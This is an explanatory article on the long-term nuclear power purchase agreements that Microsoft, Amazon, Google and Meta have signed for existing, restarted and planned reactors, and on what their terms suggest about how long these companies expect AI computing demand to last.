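# What long-term power contracts and nuclear deals show about how long AI companies expect demand to last

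## Why would a power contract say anything about expectations of AI?

Since 2024 the largest American technology companies have signed contracts for electricity that run for 15 to 20 years or more, several of them with the owners of nuclear power stations. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, known as hyperscalers because they run very large data centres, are expanding those centres largely for artificial intelligence. *Beyond the Hype*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026), puts the nuclear capacity in the announced agreements at up to 13 gigawatts. The same four companies signed roughly 80 per cent of corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, measured by capacity, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026).

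The length of these contracts interests people outside the power industry because it may indicate a company's horizon, or how far ahead the company expects its demand for AI computing to last. Companies usually keep their horizons private, but a 20-year contract is public, at least in outline. The horizon matters because some people in and around the AI industry have "short timelines", meaning they expect AI to transform the economy, or most skilled work, within about five years. A power contract that ends in the late 2040s seems at odds with that expectation, but whether it is depends partly on how such contracts work and partly on how someone with short timelines should expect electricity demand to change.

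### What a company buys

A megawatt (MW), or a million watts, measures the rate at which a plant can produce electricity, while a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount one megawatt delivers in an hour. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island that had a capacity of 837 MW before it closed in 2019. Its owner, Constellation, says that is enough to power more than 800,000 average homes. In its last year, the reactor ran at full output 96.3 per cent of the time. At that rate it would produce about 7.1 million MWh a year (837 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.963), or about 141 million MWh over a 20-year contract.

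Solar farms with the same rating would yield far less. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, estimate in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that solar farms typically average 15 to 25 per cent of their rated output. Rated capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity a company has bought.

The usual contract is a power purchase agreement (PPA), in which a company buys a plant's electricity, its clean-energy certificates, or both at agreed prices for a set number of years. This period, called the term, starts when the plant first delivers power, which may be years after signing.

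In a physical PPA, as the law firm Pillsbury explains, the buyer takes title to the electricity and receives it over the grid, so the buyer has to be in the same grid region as the plant. In a virtual PPA, no electricity changes hands between the two parties. The buyer still buys power from its local utility, the plant sells into the wholesale market, and the two settle the difference between the market price and a fixed price. Suppose, hypothetically, that the fixed price is $70 per MWh. If the market price is $50, the buyer owes the plant $20 per MWh; if it is $90, the plant owes the buyer $20 per MWh. On the output of a reactor like the one above, a $20 gap comes to about $140 million a year.

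A company can also buy certificates without the power. Meta did this in its 20-year agreement for the 1,121 MW Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois. Pendleton and Schuessler point out that the plant still sells its power to the regional market, and Meta buys the right to count the carbon-free generation towards its clean-energy target.

These differences affect how much a buyer could lose. A company that holds a physical PPA and closes its data centres is left with electricity to resell. Under a virtual PPA, it has no electricity to resell but owes money whenever the market price falls below the fixed price, which is more likely if many data centres close at once. A buyer of certificates would have more certificates than it needs. Some contracts also include a take-or-pay clause, which sets a minimum payment the buyer owes even if it uses little or no power. According to Pillsbury, the parties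 also negotiate minimum levels of demand and penalties for under-use in the separate agreements that connect a data centre to the grid.

### Three dates in every deal

Every power deal has three dates that provide different information about the buyer, but news reports tend to give only the contract's length. Microsoft's agreement illustrates the three dates, which come from Constellation's announcement of the signing.

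| Date | Year | What it suggests about the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | 2024 | The deal looked worthwhile on what Microsoft knew then |
| First delivery | 2028 | Microsoft expected to have a use for the power four years later |
| End of a 20-year term | 2048 | Microsoft was willing to be bound that long, for whatever reason |

The signing date limits the evidence. Whatever Microsoft has learned about AI since September 2024, the decision to sign cannot reflect it.

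The delivery date is the best guide to expected demand, because a company that foresaw no use for the power in 2028 would have had little reason to contract for it. But the date marks when the seller could supply the electricity, and Microsoft might well have taken it sooner. (By 2026 Pendleton and Schuessler gave 2027 for the plant's return, which would move the end of the term to 2047.) Grid congestion also pushes companies to sign early. *Tech Giants Race To Grab Power for Data Centers* (Cuthrell, 2025) described Meta, Google and OpenAI contracting for power years before their data centres opened, when more than 1,480 gigawatts of renewable, nuclear and hydrogen capacity were waiting for access to transmission lines. A long gap between signing and delivery may therefore reflect the wait for grid access more than a company's foresight about demand.

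A contract's end date seems to be the date most directly related to how long a company expects demand to last. The buyer may also have had the least say over that date, and most of the disagreement about these contracts is about it.

Long power contracts are puzzling if AI will transform the economy within five years, as people with short timelines expect. Counting from September 2024, those five years end in September 2029, when only one or two of the 20 years of Microsoft's contract will have passed. The mismatch is greater for Amazon's 2025 agreement with the power company Talen, under which deliveries rise in steps to the full 1.9 gigawatts by 2032 and continue until 2042. Five years after that agreement, deliveries will not yet have reached full volume.

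### From a commitment to a belief

If a power contract would cost a company a lot of money should demand vanish, signing it is some evidence that the company expects demand to last. Brian Janous said on the podcast *Catalyst*, as Latitude Media reported, that promising billions of dollars to electric utilities is "a hard pill to swallow" for a company that is not fully convinced it has a customer.

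People who argue about AI timelines use the same logic when they challenge each other to bets. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, a commenter replied to the claim that there is a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. The commenter wrote that anyone who believed this should accept a bet that either loses $1,000 or gains $3,000. The bet can test that belief because it specifies an event, a date and a stake. At a probability of 25 per cent, the expected gain is 0.25 × $3,000 − 0.75 × $1,000, which is zero, so a person should accept only if they think the event is more likely than that.

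A power contract is much weaker evidence of what a company expects from AI. Its terms don't refer to any event in AI, and its value depends on the price of electricity as well as on demand for computing. The buyer also gets power it can use in the meantime. A signed contract is stronger evidence if a firm that doubted the demand would have been much less willing to sign it, but that is hard to judge from outside.

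Few writers have tried to infer a view about AI timelines from the length of a power contract, and none seems to have worked the argument out fully. Tony Lenoir, an analyst at 451 Research, comes closest. He told S&P Global that the nuclear deals, together with the agreement by Google's parent company to buy the power producer Intersect for $4.75 billion, are evidence that the hyperscalers believe the demand is real. That is a fair inference, but it is about whether the demand exists, not how long it will last, and a company could be quite sure of its demand in 2030 without having an opinion about 2045.

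A large number of contracts also doesn't mean a large number of independent judgements. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in the AI company Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. S&P Global (2025) reports that technology and power executives at an industry meeting cited the deal as support for their view that electricity demand would soar. If power companies are confident because technology companies have made commitments, their own commitments add little new evidence. Investors were less sure. In a Bank of America survey that month, 45 per cent of 172 fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk to the economy.

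### A long market, or a long-lived power plant

On one reading, a firm that signs a 20-year power contract expects a long and fairly ordinary market for AI. Fixing the price of its electricity in 2045 implies that it expects to be in business then, with data centres to run and customers who pay for them. Someone who expected machines to take over most skilled work by 2030, with unforeseeable consequences, would seem to have little use for such a contract.

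Parts of this reading appear in the press and in business advice. Fortune (2025) described Meta's Clinton deal as a way of signalling that the company is preparing for a future built with AI, but the example is awkward because Clinton's electricity does not go to Meta's data centres. The advisory firm Stout makes a more careful point in an article on financial models. It says an operator that prices a 15-year PPA on the usual growth forecasts is "implicitly underwriting the assumption" that four companies will keep spending at an unprecedented pace for the whole contract. But a firm can make that assumption without having considered it. Stout complains that many of these models run a single scenario and never test it. A long contract based on such a model may not reflect any view about the 2040s.

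Another reading is that contract length reflects how power plants are financed and is little evidence of what buyers expect from AI. Developers borrow against the income a contract guarantees, and lenders want that income to last long enough to repay them. Pillsbury gives 10 to 20 years as the normal term for this reason, but adds that some data-centre operators and hyperscalers would prefer five to ten so that they can adapt as technology and markets change. If buyers want shorter terms, a 20-year contract is a concession to the seller, and sellers have lately been able to ask for one. Caileen Gamache, a lawyer who negotiates these agreements, told S&P Global that the PPA market is largely a "sellers' market", and Stout reports that terms have lengthened from 10 to 12 years to 15 to 20 as demand for capacity exceeded supply.

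Pendleton and Schuessler are the clearest critics of the idea that these deals show patience. People routinely describe technology and nuclear companies as natural allies with "deep pockets and long planning horizons". Pendleton and Schuessler call this misleading because they see a mismatch between an industry with fast product cycles and one that needs decades of steady operation to recover its costs. In a podcast episode for Latitude Media, Stephen Lacey describes a similar tension between the rapid iteration of AI and the decades-long investment cycles of the power system. Neither source discusses AI timelines, but both help explain how a company with a short planning horizon could sign a long contract, since the industry it buys from sells no other kind.

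Even given the financing explanation, the contracts are some evidence of what buyers expect, because a buyer that thought demand would collapse by 2030 could have refused the terms. The evidence is weaker if accepting them cost the buyer little. Patel and Dean put power generation at only about 7 per cent of the cost of a data centre, against 60 to 70 per cent for chips, and argue that doubling spending on generation could easily be worth it if the power came sooner. Their figure covers the cost of building generation, not payments under a PPA. Still, if electricity is such a small part of the total cost, a firm in a hurry might agree to 20 years mainly to secure the first five.

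### Lasting demand and an unchanged world

A firm can believe that demand for AI will last without believing that the world will stay much as it is. A long contract therefore doesn't imply that the firm expects an ordinary future.

Signing a power contract for 20 years suggests that a company doesn't expect AI to collapse, but it is little evidence against the company expecting AI to remake the economy. Two scenarios by Patel and Dean show why, though their numbers are meant as aids to thought and not as predictions. In the first, explosive growth, AI automates so much work that world output grows by 30 per cent in 2035, and by 2036 the leading company is adding a gigawatt of computing infrastructure every week. AI would then draw twice as much power worldwide as the United States now generates, and a company holding 835 MW at a price agreed in 2024 would be very glad to have it. In the second,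 an AI winter, investment crashes around 2029 and grows by only 5 per cent a year from 2032. A contract that began deliveries in 2028 would run into the crash within a year or so.

The companies most confident that AI will bring radical change might also have the most reason to sign power contracts. A December 2025 commentary by Latitude Media lists the assumptions behind forecasts of high power demand. Among them is the belief that large language models will lead to artificial general intelligence and will improve as companies add computing power, which takes more energy. If that belief is wrong, according to the commentary, returns will fail to appear, data centre construction will pause and the power sector will be left with stranded assets. However, the commentary is about forecasts of overall demand, not the length of any contract.

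In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, Microsoft's chief executive said AI may be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, and that changes which took 70 or perhaps 150 years then may take 20 or 25 now. That is too slow to count as a short timeline, but it is about as long as Microsoft's contract for power from Three Mile Island. Microsoft could therefore be buying power for the whole of an upheaval it expects.

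Demand for AI is also not quite the same as demand for electricity. Pendleton and Schuessler think it plausible that advances in chips, software or cooling will cut the energy that computing needs. Cheaper computing might increase use enough to offset the saving. If it doesn't, a company could be right that its customers will want AI for decades and still end up, some years into a 20-year contract, paying for power it doesn't need.

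## What have AI companies signed for existing and restarted reactors?

Nearly all the nuclear power that the hyperscalers expect to receive before 2030 will come from reactors built decades ago. Most of these reactors already supply the grid. Two have closed, and their owners are preparing to restart them. Owners are also planning uprates, in which they replace equipment such as turbines and get permission to run a reactor at higher output.

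The table lists the main contracts. Where the companies have announced a contract's length but not its final year, the end date is based on the assumption that the term starts at first delivery.

| Buyer, plant and owner | Announced | First delivery | End of term | MW | What the buyer gets | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania (Constellation) | Sept 2024 | 2027 (target) | 2047 | 835 | Electricity through the grid | Closed; restart work under way |
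| Meta: Clinton, Illinois (Constellation) | June 2025 | 2027 | 2047 | 1,121 | Clean-energy certificates | Running |
| Amazon: Susquehanna, Pennsylvania (Talen) | June 2025 | In steps, full volume by 2032 | 2042 | About 1,900 | Electricity through the grid | Running |
| Google: Duane Arnold, Iowa (NextEra) | Oct 2025 | Early 2029 (target) | 2054 | 615 | Electricity through the grid | Closed; restart planned |
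| Meta: Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley, Ohio and Pennsylvania (Vistra) | Jan 2026 | Late 2026, full volume by 2034 | About 2046 | 2,609 | Electricity and capacity | Running; 433 MW of uprates to come |
| Amazon: Calvert Cliffs, Maryland (Constellation) | Sept 2026 | Uprates in 2030–32 | 20-year term | 690 | Electricity through the grid | Running; 190 MW of uprates to come |
| Google: uprates at 11 reactors (Constellation) | Oct 2026 | From 2028 | 2048 or later | About 890 | Electricity through the grid | Uprates planned |

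Together the contracts cover about 8,700 MW. Roughly 5,700 MW, or two-thirds, comes from reactors that were running when the buyer signed. A contract for a running reactor adds no electricity to the grid unless the owner would otherwise have closed the reactor. Other plants will have to supply the extra power that the buyer's new data centres need.

### The restart at Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had two reactors. Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979 and never ran again. Unit 1 ran until 20 September 2019, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Crane Clean Energy Center (CCEC)* page. Its owner closed it because it could not compete with cheap natural gas.

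Exactly five years later, Constellation announced that Microsoft would buy the reactor's output for 20 years. Constellation renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center, after a former chief executive. The electricity will go into the regional grid, which the operator PJM manages across 13 states and the District of Columbia, rather than directly to Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft will count it against what its data centres in that region use.

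Microsoft and the owner of Three Mile Island have not published the price in their contract. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TMI owner says Pa. nuclear plant is on track to reopen*, Microsoft has promised to pay more than today's prices for power equal to the plant's entire production. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated in 2024 that Microsoft would pay roughly $110 to $115 per MWh. If the reactor runs as reliably as it did before it closed, the total would be about $800 million a year, or $16 billion over the contract.

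Constellation plans to spend about $1.6 billion on the restart, including work on the turbine, the generator, the main transformer and the cooling and control systems. Spread over 20 years of output, that is about $11 per MWh before interest. If the Jefferies estimate of Microsoft's price is close, Microsoft is paying far more than that, and the difference has to cover fuel, staff, interest and Constellation's profit.

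In November 2025 the Department of Energy approved a $1 billion low-interest loan to Constellation, equal to more than 60 per cent of the planned spending. The Inquirer reports that critics such as the Cato Institute, which generally opposes subsidies, object to public money supporting power that would otherwise be unprofitable. The loan makes it harder to infer Microsoft's expectations from the deal, because it may have let Constellation offer better terms than a private lender would have allowed.

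#### The grid connection

Constellation moved its restart target from 2028 to 2027 after PJM approved an early request to reconnect the plant. But in March 2026, the company disclosed that PJM expected some of the necessary transmission upgrades to take until 2031. Constellation's chief executive, Joseph Dominguez, told investors that the company still expected to start the unit in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks regulator's help for 2027 plant restart*.

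Constellation proposed using grid rights from another of its plants. In PJM, a generator with "capacity interconnection rights" can sell into the capacity market, which pays plants to be available when the grid needs them. Constellation held such rights for two 380 MW units at Eddystone, a gas and oil plant near Philadelphia. It had planned to close both units in 2025, but emergency orders from the US energy secretary kept them open. On 31 March 2026, Constellation asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, to let it move the rights to Three Mile Island. It argued that the Eddystone units could obey the emergency orders without the rights.

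On 1 June, FERC agreed to the transfer, which covers 760 MW, or about nine-tenths of the reactor's output. *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that FERC found the transfer could "potentially" allow the plant to be fully operational before the end of 2030. That is more cautious than Constellation's schedule, and it means the reactor could start in 2027 but be unable to deliver all its power for a few years.

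#### The licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, must also approve the restart. *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (World Nuclear News, 28 September 2026) reported that the commission had found no significant environmental impact. Constellation still needs the NRC to grant an exemption and three licence amendments. It plans to load fuel in spring 2027 and deliver power by that summer or autumn. Its web page, *Crane Clean Energy Center*, still gives 2027 as the date.

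Some people doubt that the restart will happen on time, or at all. Neil Chatterjee, a former chair of FERC, wrote in January 2026 that it "will never work", citing the plant's old technology and the number of agencies involved. The Inquirer points out that he had become a lobbyist for solar power. Environmental groups have told regulators that the plans are rushed and incomplete. FERC's decision and the environmental review have since weakened Chatterjee's argument about the agencies, but his argument about the technology is harder to settle before the reactor runs.

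The approvals that Constellation is seeking would let the reactor operate only until 19 April 2034, when its previous licence was due to expire. If the reactor starts supplying power in autumn 2027, they would cover about six and a half years of Microsoft's 20-year contract. The remaining thirteen and a half years depend on an extension to 2054, which Constellation plans to seek separately.

The companies haven't said what happens to the contract if the NRC refuses the extension. But Microsoft has agreed to buy what the plant produces, and the plant can't operate without a licence, so Microsoft is committed for 20 years only if the NRC allows the plant to run that long. This makes the 2047 end date less firm than it looks, though Microsoft can't use it to leave the contract at will, because the decision belongs to the NRC.

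#### Who bears the risk

Constellation carries most of the risk until the reactor starts. It is paying for equipment, fuel and staff, and had more than 550 full-time employees on site by June 2026. Under the announced terms, Microsoft pays only for power. If the project fails, Microsoft would mainly lose the power it was counting on and would have to replace it in a region where supply is tight.

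Once the reactor runs, Microsoft takes on the risk that electricity prices fall or that it needs less power. Constellation's remaining risk would be losing Microsoft as a customer. Constellation would then have to sell the power in the same kind of market that led to the reactor's closure in 2019, while also repaying a $1 billion loan.

### Meta's contracts with plants that had faced closure

Meta's agreement with Constellation for the Clinton plant, announced in June 2025, covers certificates but not electricity. Payments are due to start in 2027, when a state programme that supports the plant ends.

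Clinton had been due to close that year for financial reasons. Pendleton and Schuessler say Meta's commitment gave Constellation the certainty to reverse the closure and renew the plant's operating licence for 20 years. By their account, Meta affected how much electricity the grid will have in the 2030s, even though it isn't buying the plant's electricity.

The Clinton deal is weak evidence of how much computing Meta expects to do, because certificates don't supply a data centre with electricity. For its more immediate needs, Meta was relying on natural gas. O'Brien (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta just inked a 20-year deal*, reported that the utility Entergy was hurrying to build gas plants in Louisiana for a very large Meta data centre.

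At Clinton, Meta risks buying certificates it doesn't need, either because its data centres use less electricity than planned or because it stops caring about its clean-energy target. Constellation must still sell the electricity, so it remains exposed to falling power prices unless the certificate payments rise to compensate. The companies haven't disclosed whether the payments rise this way.

Meta's contracts with Vistra, announced in January 2026, are more closely tied to its need for power. Meta will buy 2,176 MW of energy and capacity from two running plants in Ohio, Perry and Davis-Besse, and another 433 MW from uprates at those plants and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. The power will go to the grids that serve Meta's operations, including Prometheus, a large computing cluster in New Albany, Ohio. According to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*,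 the purchases begin in late 2026 and reach the full 2,609 MW by 2034.

As at Three Mile Island, the contracts outlast some of the licences. American reactors start with a 40-year licence, which the NRC can extend by 20 years at a time. Every reactor in the Vistra deal has already had one extension, and the current licences run out on these dates:

- Beaver Valley 1 in 2036
- Davis-Besse in 2037
- Perry in 2046
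- Beaver Valley 2 in 2047

Davis-Besse's licence would therefore expire about halfway through the 20 years. Pendleton and Schuessler say the deal depends on the NRC approving the life extensions and uprates. Vistra says the contracts give it the certainty to seek those extensions.

This may partly explain why the owner of a running reactor wants a 20-year contract. It must decide whether to spend money on keeping an old plant open for another 20 years, even though it has no new one to finance. The three plants in the Vistra deal were on a path to retirement as recently as 2020. An owner with that history has good reason to want a customer for the whole next licence period before it invests.

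Vistra mainly risks spending on uprates that arrive late or cost more than planned. It also gives up the chance to sell at higher prices if electricity becomes scarcer. How much it gives up depends on the contract price, which neither company has disclosed. Meta is taking more risk than at Clinton because it is buying more than twice as many megawatts and will receive power as well as certificates. If its Ohio data centres needed less than planned, it could use the electricity elsewhere on the same grid or resell it, but it would lose money if the market price had fallen.

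### Amazon's contracts at Susquehanna and Calvert Cliffs

Amazon first tried to take power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It bought a neighbouring data centre campus from Talen and proposed to connect it to the plant "behind the meter", meaning without sending the electricity over the public grid. FERC rejected the proposal in November 2024 because, according to Pendleton and Schuessler, it thought the arrangement didn't adequately protect other customers from paying more of the grid's costs.

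Under the agreement Amazon and Talen announced in June 2025, the power goes through the grid instead, which doesn't require FERC's approval. This may also have made the commitment safer for Amazon, because any power the campus doesn't need can go to Amazon's other sites in the region or to another buyer.

The stepped rise in Amazon's purchases from Susquehanna up to 2032 is some of the best evidence in these deals about expected demand. The delivery date at Three Mile Island depends on repairs and permits, and Meta's later purchases from Vistra depend on when the uprates are finished. But Susquehanna's reactors are already running, so Amazon is probably increasing its purchases gradually because it expects its own need for power to keep growing into the early 2030s. Grid work or Talen's existing sales may also have affected the schedule.

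The end date is less informative. Amazon's contract ends in 2042, earlier than any other contract in the table with a known or estimated end date, but Amazon kept the right to continue. Those terms are equally consistent with Amazon being confident about demand in 2032 but unsure about 2045, and with Amazon simply having negotiated well.

Talen now has about half its output under long-term contracts, which protect it if electricity prices fall and make it less dependent on federal tax credits for nuclear generation. But it relies heavily on one customer, Amazon, and won't gain much on that half if prices rise above what Amazon pays. Amazon's risk grows each time the contracted volume increases. If its demand levelled off in 2029, that volume could keep rising for the next three years, unless the contract lets Amazon slow the increases.

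Amazon signed a second large nuclear contract on 30 September 2026, this time with Constellation for 690 MW from Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. About 500 MW of this is existing output, and 190 MW will come from uprates between 2030 and 2032. Constellation puts the resulting investment at more than $3 billion, including improvements across the whole 1,790 MW plant. Amazon's commitment should also help Constellation renew the plant's licence for another 20 years.

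Constellation says the Calvert Cliffs agreement will help Amazon manage its energy costs across the region, while all of the plant's electricity continues to flow to the grid. A large customer that expects electricity to become more expensive might want the protection of a fixed price even if it expects its own demand to stay flat. The deal may therefore reflect Amazon's view of power prices as much as its view of AI. It also exposes Amazon to the risk that prices fall and its competitors buy the same electricity for less.

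### Google's restart and its contracts for uprates

Google has backed the restart of Duane Arnold, a 615 MW reactor in Iowa that closed in 2020. According to press reports in October 2025, Google's contract with the owner, NextEra Energy, lasts 25 years, and the restart is planned for early 2029. On that schedule, Google would buy power until 2054, seven years after Microsoft's contract at Three Mile Island is due to end.

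NextEra and Google face much the same risks as Constellation and Microsoft. NextEra has to get an old reactor working and licensed before it can sell the power, and Google has to plan for possible delays. Google also faces a longer period in which its needs or the price of electricity could change. It would receive less than two years of power in the first five years after signing.

Few reactors are available for this kind of deal. *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) describes three closed American plants that are restarting with help from the same federal approach. A buyer who wants more nuclear power than that within a few years has to turn to uprates, which cost more. In October 2026 Google agreed to a 20-year PPA that will support about 890 MW of uprates at 11 Constellation reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The first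 uprate is due in 2028.

Constellation (2026) expects to invest more than $4.3 billion in this work, or about $4.8 million for each added megawatt, compared with $1.9 million at Three Mile Island. Constellation bears the risk of cost overruns, unless the contract passes some of them to Google, and it has 11 reactors to upgrade instead of one to restart. But a delay at one reactor needn't stop the others, so Google is less likely to end up with nothing.

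The federal government may also take on some of the risk. The Department of Energy has conditionally committed to guarantee up to $5 billion in loans for uprates at Constellation's nuclear plants. The loans would run for 30 years, at interest only 0.375 percentage points above the government's own borrowing rate. They would outlast a 20-year contract by up to a decade, so repayment would depend partly on what Constellation could earn from the reactors after Google's obligation ended.

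Google and Constellation also agreed to a shorter but larger deal, a 15-year "financial energy load following agreement" covering 2,700 MW in PJM's region. A financial agreement works much like a virtual PPA. "Load following" normally means the volume rises and falls with the customer's use.

The published summary doesn't show how far the volume can fall. If it can fall as far as Google's actual consumption does, Google has protected itself against high prices without promising to use any particular amount of power. The agreement would then be little evidence of how far ahead Google expects to need the power, despite being three times the size of the PPA. If there is a high minimum, Google has made one of the largest commitments by any AI company to buy power into the 2040s.

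## What have they committed to for reactors that do not yet exist?

Restarts and uprates can supply only limited power, so the hyperscalers have also made agreements with companies planning to build new reactors. Most of the designs are small modular reactors (SMRs), which usually produce less than about 300 MW. Developers hope to make them largely in factories. No SMR yet operates at commercial scale in the United States, according to Pendleton and Schuessler.

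The announced capacity totals about 11,350 MW, more than the companies have contracted from existing and restarted reactors. But the published terms firmly commit them to buying very little of it.

| Buyer and developer | Headline MW | Target for first delivery | What the buyer has committed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Kairos Power | 500 | 2030 | Backing for a 50 MW purchase by a utility; further purchases planned | First 50 MW under construction |
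| Google: Elementl | 1,800 | By 2035 | Early funding for three sites | No construction |
| Amazon: X-energy | Over 5,000 | 2030s | Shares in X-energy, development funding, option on the first 320 MW | No construction |
| Meta: TerraPower | 2,800 | 2032 | Funding for two units, rights to the output of six more | No construction; similar reactor under way in Wyoming |
| Meta: Oklo | 1,200 | 2030 | Prepayment for power | Site work due to start in 2026 |
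| Microsoft: Helion | 50 | 2028 | Purchase contract | Fusion, which no company yet sells as electricity |

These commitments bind the buyers to very different degrees:

- Under a firm purchase, the buyer must pay for the power once the plant delivers it.
- With a prepayment, the buyer pays for power before the plant exists. Development funding also comes early, but it covers work such as site studies and permits and may not buy any power.
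- An equity stake makes the buyer a part-owner of the reactor company. The stake can gain value even if the buyer never uses the power.
- An option lets the buyer take the power later without obliging it to.
- A statement of intent, such as a target for 2039, obliges nobody to do anything.

### Google's first reactor and its three sites

Google's agreement with Kairos is the only one of the five fission deals that has a reactor under construction. In 2024 the two companies planned a series of plants totalling 500 MW by 2035. Kairos will develop, build and run them, and Google will buy the energy and its environmental benefits through PPAs.

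The first plant, Hermes 2 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, should start operating in 2030. With Google's backing, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, will buy up to 50 MW from it for the grid that serves Google's data centres in Tennessee and Alabama.

Kairos Power (2026) announced that construction of Hermes 2 began on 17 April 2026, after the NRC had issued a permit. The reactor is cooled by molten fluoride salt instead of water, and Kairos is building a smaller test version next door so that it can apply what it learns. In September it completed tests on a mockup of the cavity that will hold the Hermes 2 reactor, checking parts of the concrete shielding and the equipment for remote maintenance, according to World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026). There is no public sign so far that Hermes 2 will miss its date, but to meet the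 2035 target Kairos would have to add nine times Hermes 2's capacity in the following five years.

Google's agreement with Elementl, a project developer, is looser. Google is helping to fund early work on three sites of 600 MW each, and Elementl was to choose the reactor design later. Pendleton and Schuessler see both urgency and caution in this. Preparing sites first saves time, and it lets Google wait to see which design works.

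In June 2026 Elementl Power (2026) announced plans for a plant of up to 1,500 MW in south-east Ohio that would use the BWRX-300, an SMR from GE Vernova Hitachi. Elementl has asked PJM to connect the first 600 MW. It is unclear whether this is one of the three sites that Google is funding. Elementl expects to start building in 2030 and finish the first unit in 2034, but it has not yet made a final investment decision. If the other sites follow a similar schedule, 1,800 MW by 2035 looks ambitious.

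On 29 September 2026 the NRC issued TVA the first American construction permit for a BWRX-300, for a site in Tennessee, according to GE Vernova's *NRC issues first U.S. construction permit for a BWRX-300 small modular reactor* (2026). That should make it easier for Elementl to license the same design in Ohio.

### Amazon's options on X-energy reactors

The largest announced figure is from Amazon and X-energy, which aim to bring more than 5 GW online by 2039. X-energy called this a "deployment target" when they announced the collaboration in October 2024. Its Xe-100 reactor produces 80 MW, so 5 GW would take about 63 of them.

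Amazon has invested in the company as well as its projects. It took part in a $500 million funding round in 2024, and a further round in 2025 brought the total to $700 million. Amazon's share is smaller, since other investors contributed to that total.

The first four reactors, totalling 320 MW, would stand near Richland, Washington. Power Magazine's *Amazon Unveils ‘Cascade’* reports that Energy Northwest, a public power agency, will build, own and run the plant. Amazon is funding early development and has the right to buy the output of these four. Energy Northwest can add eight more, and Amazon and local utilities would share their power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon updates SMR progress, with new images of proposed plant*.

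S&P Global reported that in 2024 the parties expected to draw up a term sheet, or outline, for a later PPA. They seem not to have signed the PPA itself. In the prospectus for its public share sale in April 2026, X-energy described Amazon as a company it expected to become a power customer. It also claimed a pipeline of more than 11 GW from Amazon, the chemical company Dow and the British energy company Centrica, but told investors that this figure assumed "each customer exercises its contingent rights in full".

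Amazon expects construction in Washington to start by the end of the decade and the plant to open in the 2030s. Before then, X-energy hopes to build four reactors for Dow in Texas, and by October 2026 the NRC was in the last stages of reviewing the construction permit. Fuel could also limit how fast X-energy expands. Its first fuel factory, in Tennessee, should open by mid-2028 with enough capacity for 11 reactors. Dow's four and Amazon's first four would use most of that.

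In October 2026 Amazon added a second project, a 960 MW plant in Indiana with the utility American Electric Power. The agreement covers a feasibility study. X-energy says Amazon will provide "milestone-based development capital", which suggests that Amazon will pay in stages as the work advances and could stop paying if the work stalls. D'Attaray (2026), in *Amazon Funds Nuclear Project Planned to Generate Nearly 1 Gigawatt*, described Amazon as the plant's first customer once it is running but found no confirmed start date. Even if Energy Northwest builds all 12 reactors in Washington, the two projects would total 1,920 MW, leaving more than 3,000 MW of the target without an announced site.

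### Meta's early payments to Oklo and TerraPower

Meta has probably taken on more risk than the other buyers. In December 2024 it asked developers for proposals to supply 1 to 4 GW of new nuclear power from the early 2030s. It said nuclear plants cost more and take longer than wind or solar farms, so a buyer has to get involved earlier. In January 2026 it announced agreements with Oklo and TerraPower, alongside its purchases of power from Vistra's running reactors.

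Oklo plans a 1,200 MW campus in Pike County, Ohio, in the grid region that serves Meta's Prometheus cluster. It hopes to start the first phase in 2030 and finish the campus by 2034. Power Magazine's *Meta Locks In Up to 6.6 GW of Nuclear Power* reports that Meta can prepay for power, and that Oklo will spend the money on nuclear fuel and the first phase. Neither company has disclosed the sum or the size of the first phase. If Oklo fails after spending the money, Meta could lose it unless the contract provides security.

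That risk is considerable. In 2022 the NRC denied Oklo's licence application for a 1.5 MW reactor, and the company has changed the planned size several times since. At the current 75 MW, the Ohio campus could need 16 reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Meta’s new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026). Oklo has not yet completed one. It broke ground on its first, in Idaho, in September 2025 and hopes to have it running by early 2028. The Department of Energy can authorise that reactor under a pilot programme, but Oklo is preparing an NRC application for sites like Ohio.

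Meta has agreed to fund the development of two 345 MW TerraPower reactors, which could deliver power as early as 2032. The agreement also gives Meta rights to energy from up to six more by 2035. The eight reactors together would supply about 2,800 MW, and heat stored in tanks of molten salt could raise the output to 4,000 MW for a few hours at a time.

TerraPower is further along than Oklo in that the NRC approved construction of its first reactor, in Wyoming, in March 2026. Building began in April. Hindustan Times' *America’s First Commercial Nuclear-Power Projects in a Decade Just Broke Ground* quotes the chief executive as saying the work will take 42 months, which means finishing in late 2029. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to load fuel, and it is targeting commercial operation in 2031.

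On those figures, TerraPower would have to start building Meta's first two reactors by about the middle of 2029, before the Wyoming plant has run, to finish them in 2032. In January the companies said they would identify a site within months, but they had not announced one by late April.

### Microsoft and fusion

Microsoft has no agreement with an SMR developer. In 2024 it said it did not intend to invest directly in its own nuclear plants or to own and operate any power plants. Instead, it has worked with Google and the steelmaker Nucor to pool demand, hoping that developers with several likely customers will find it easier to raise money.

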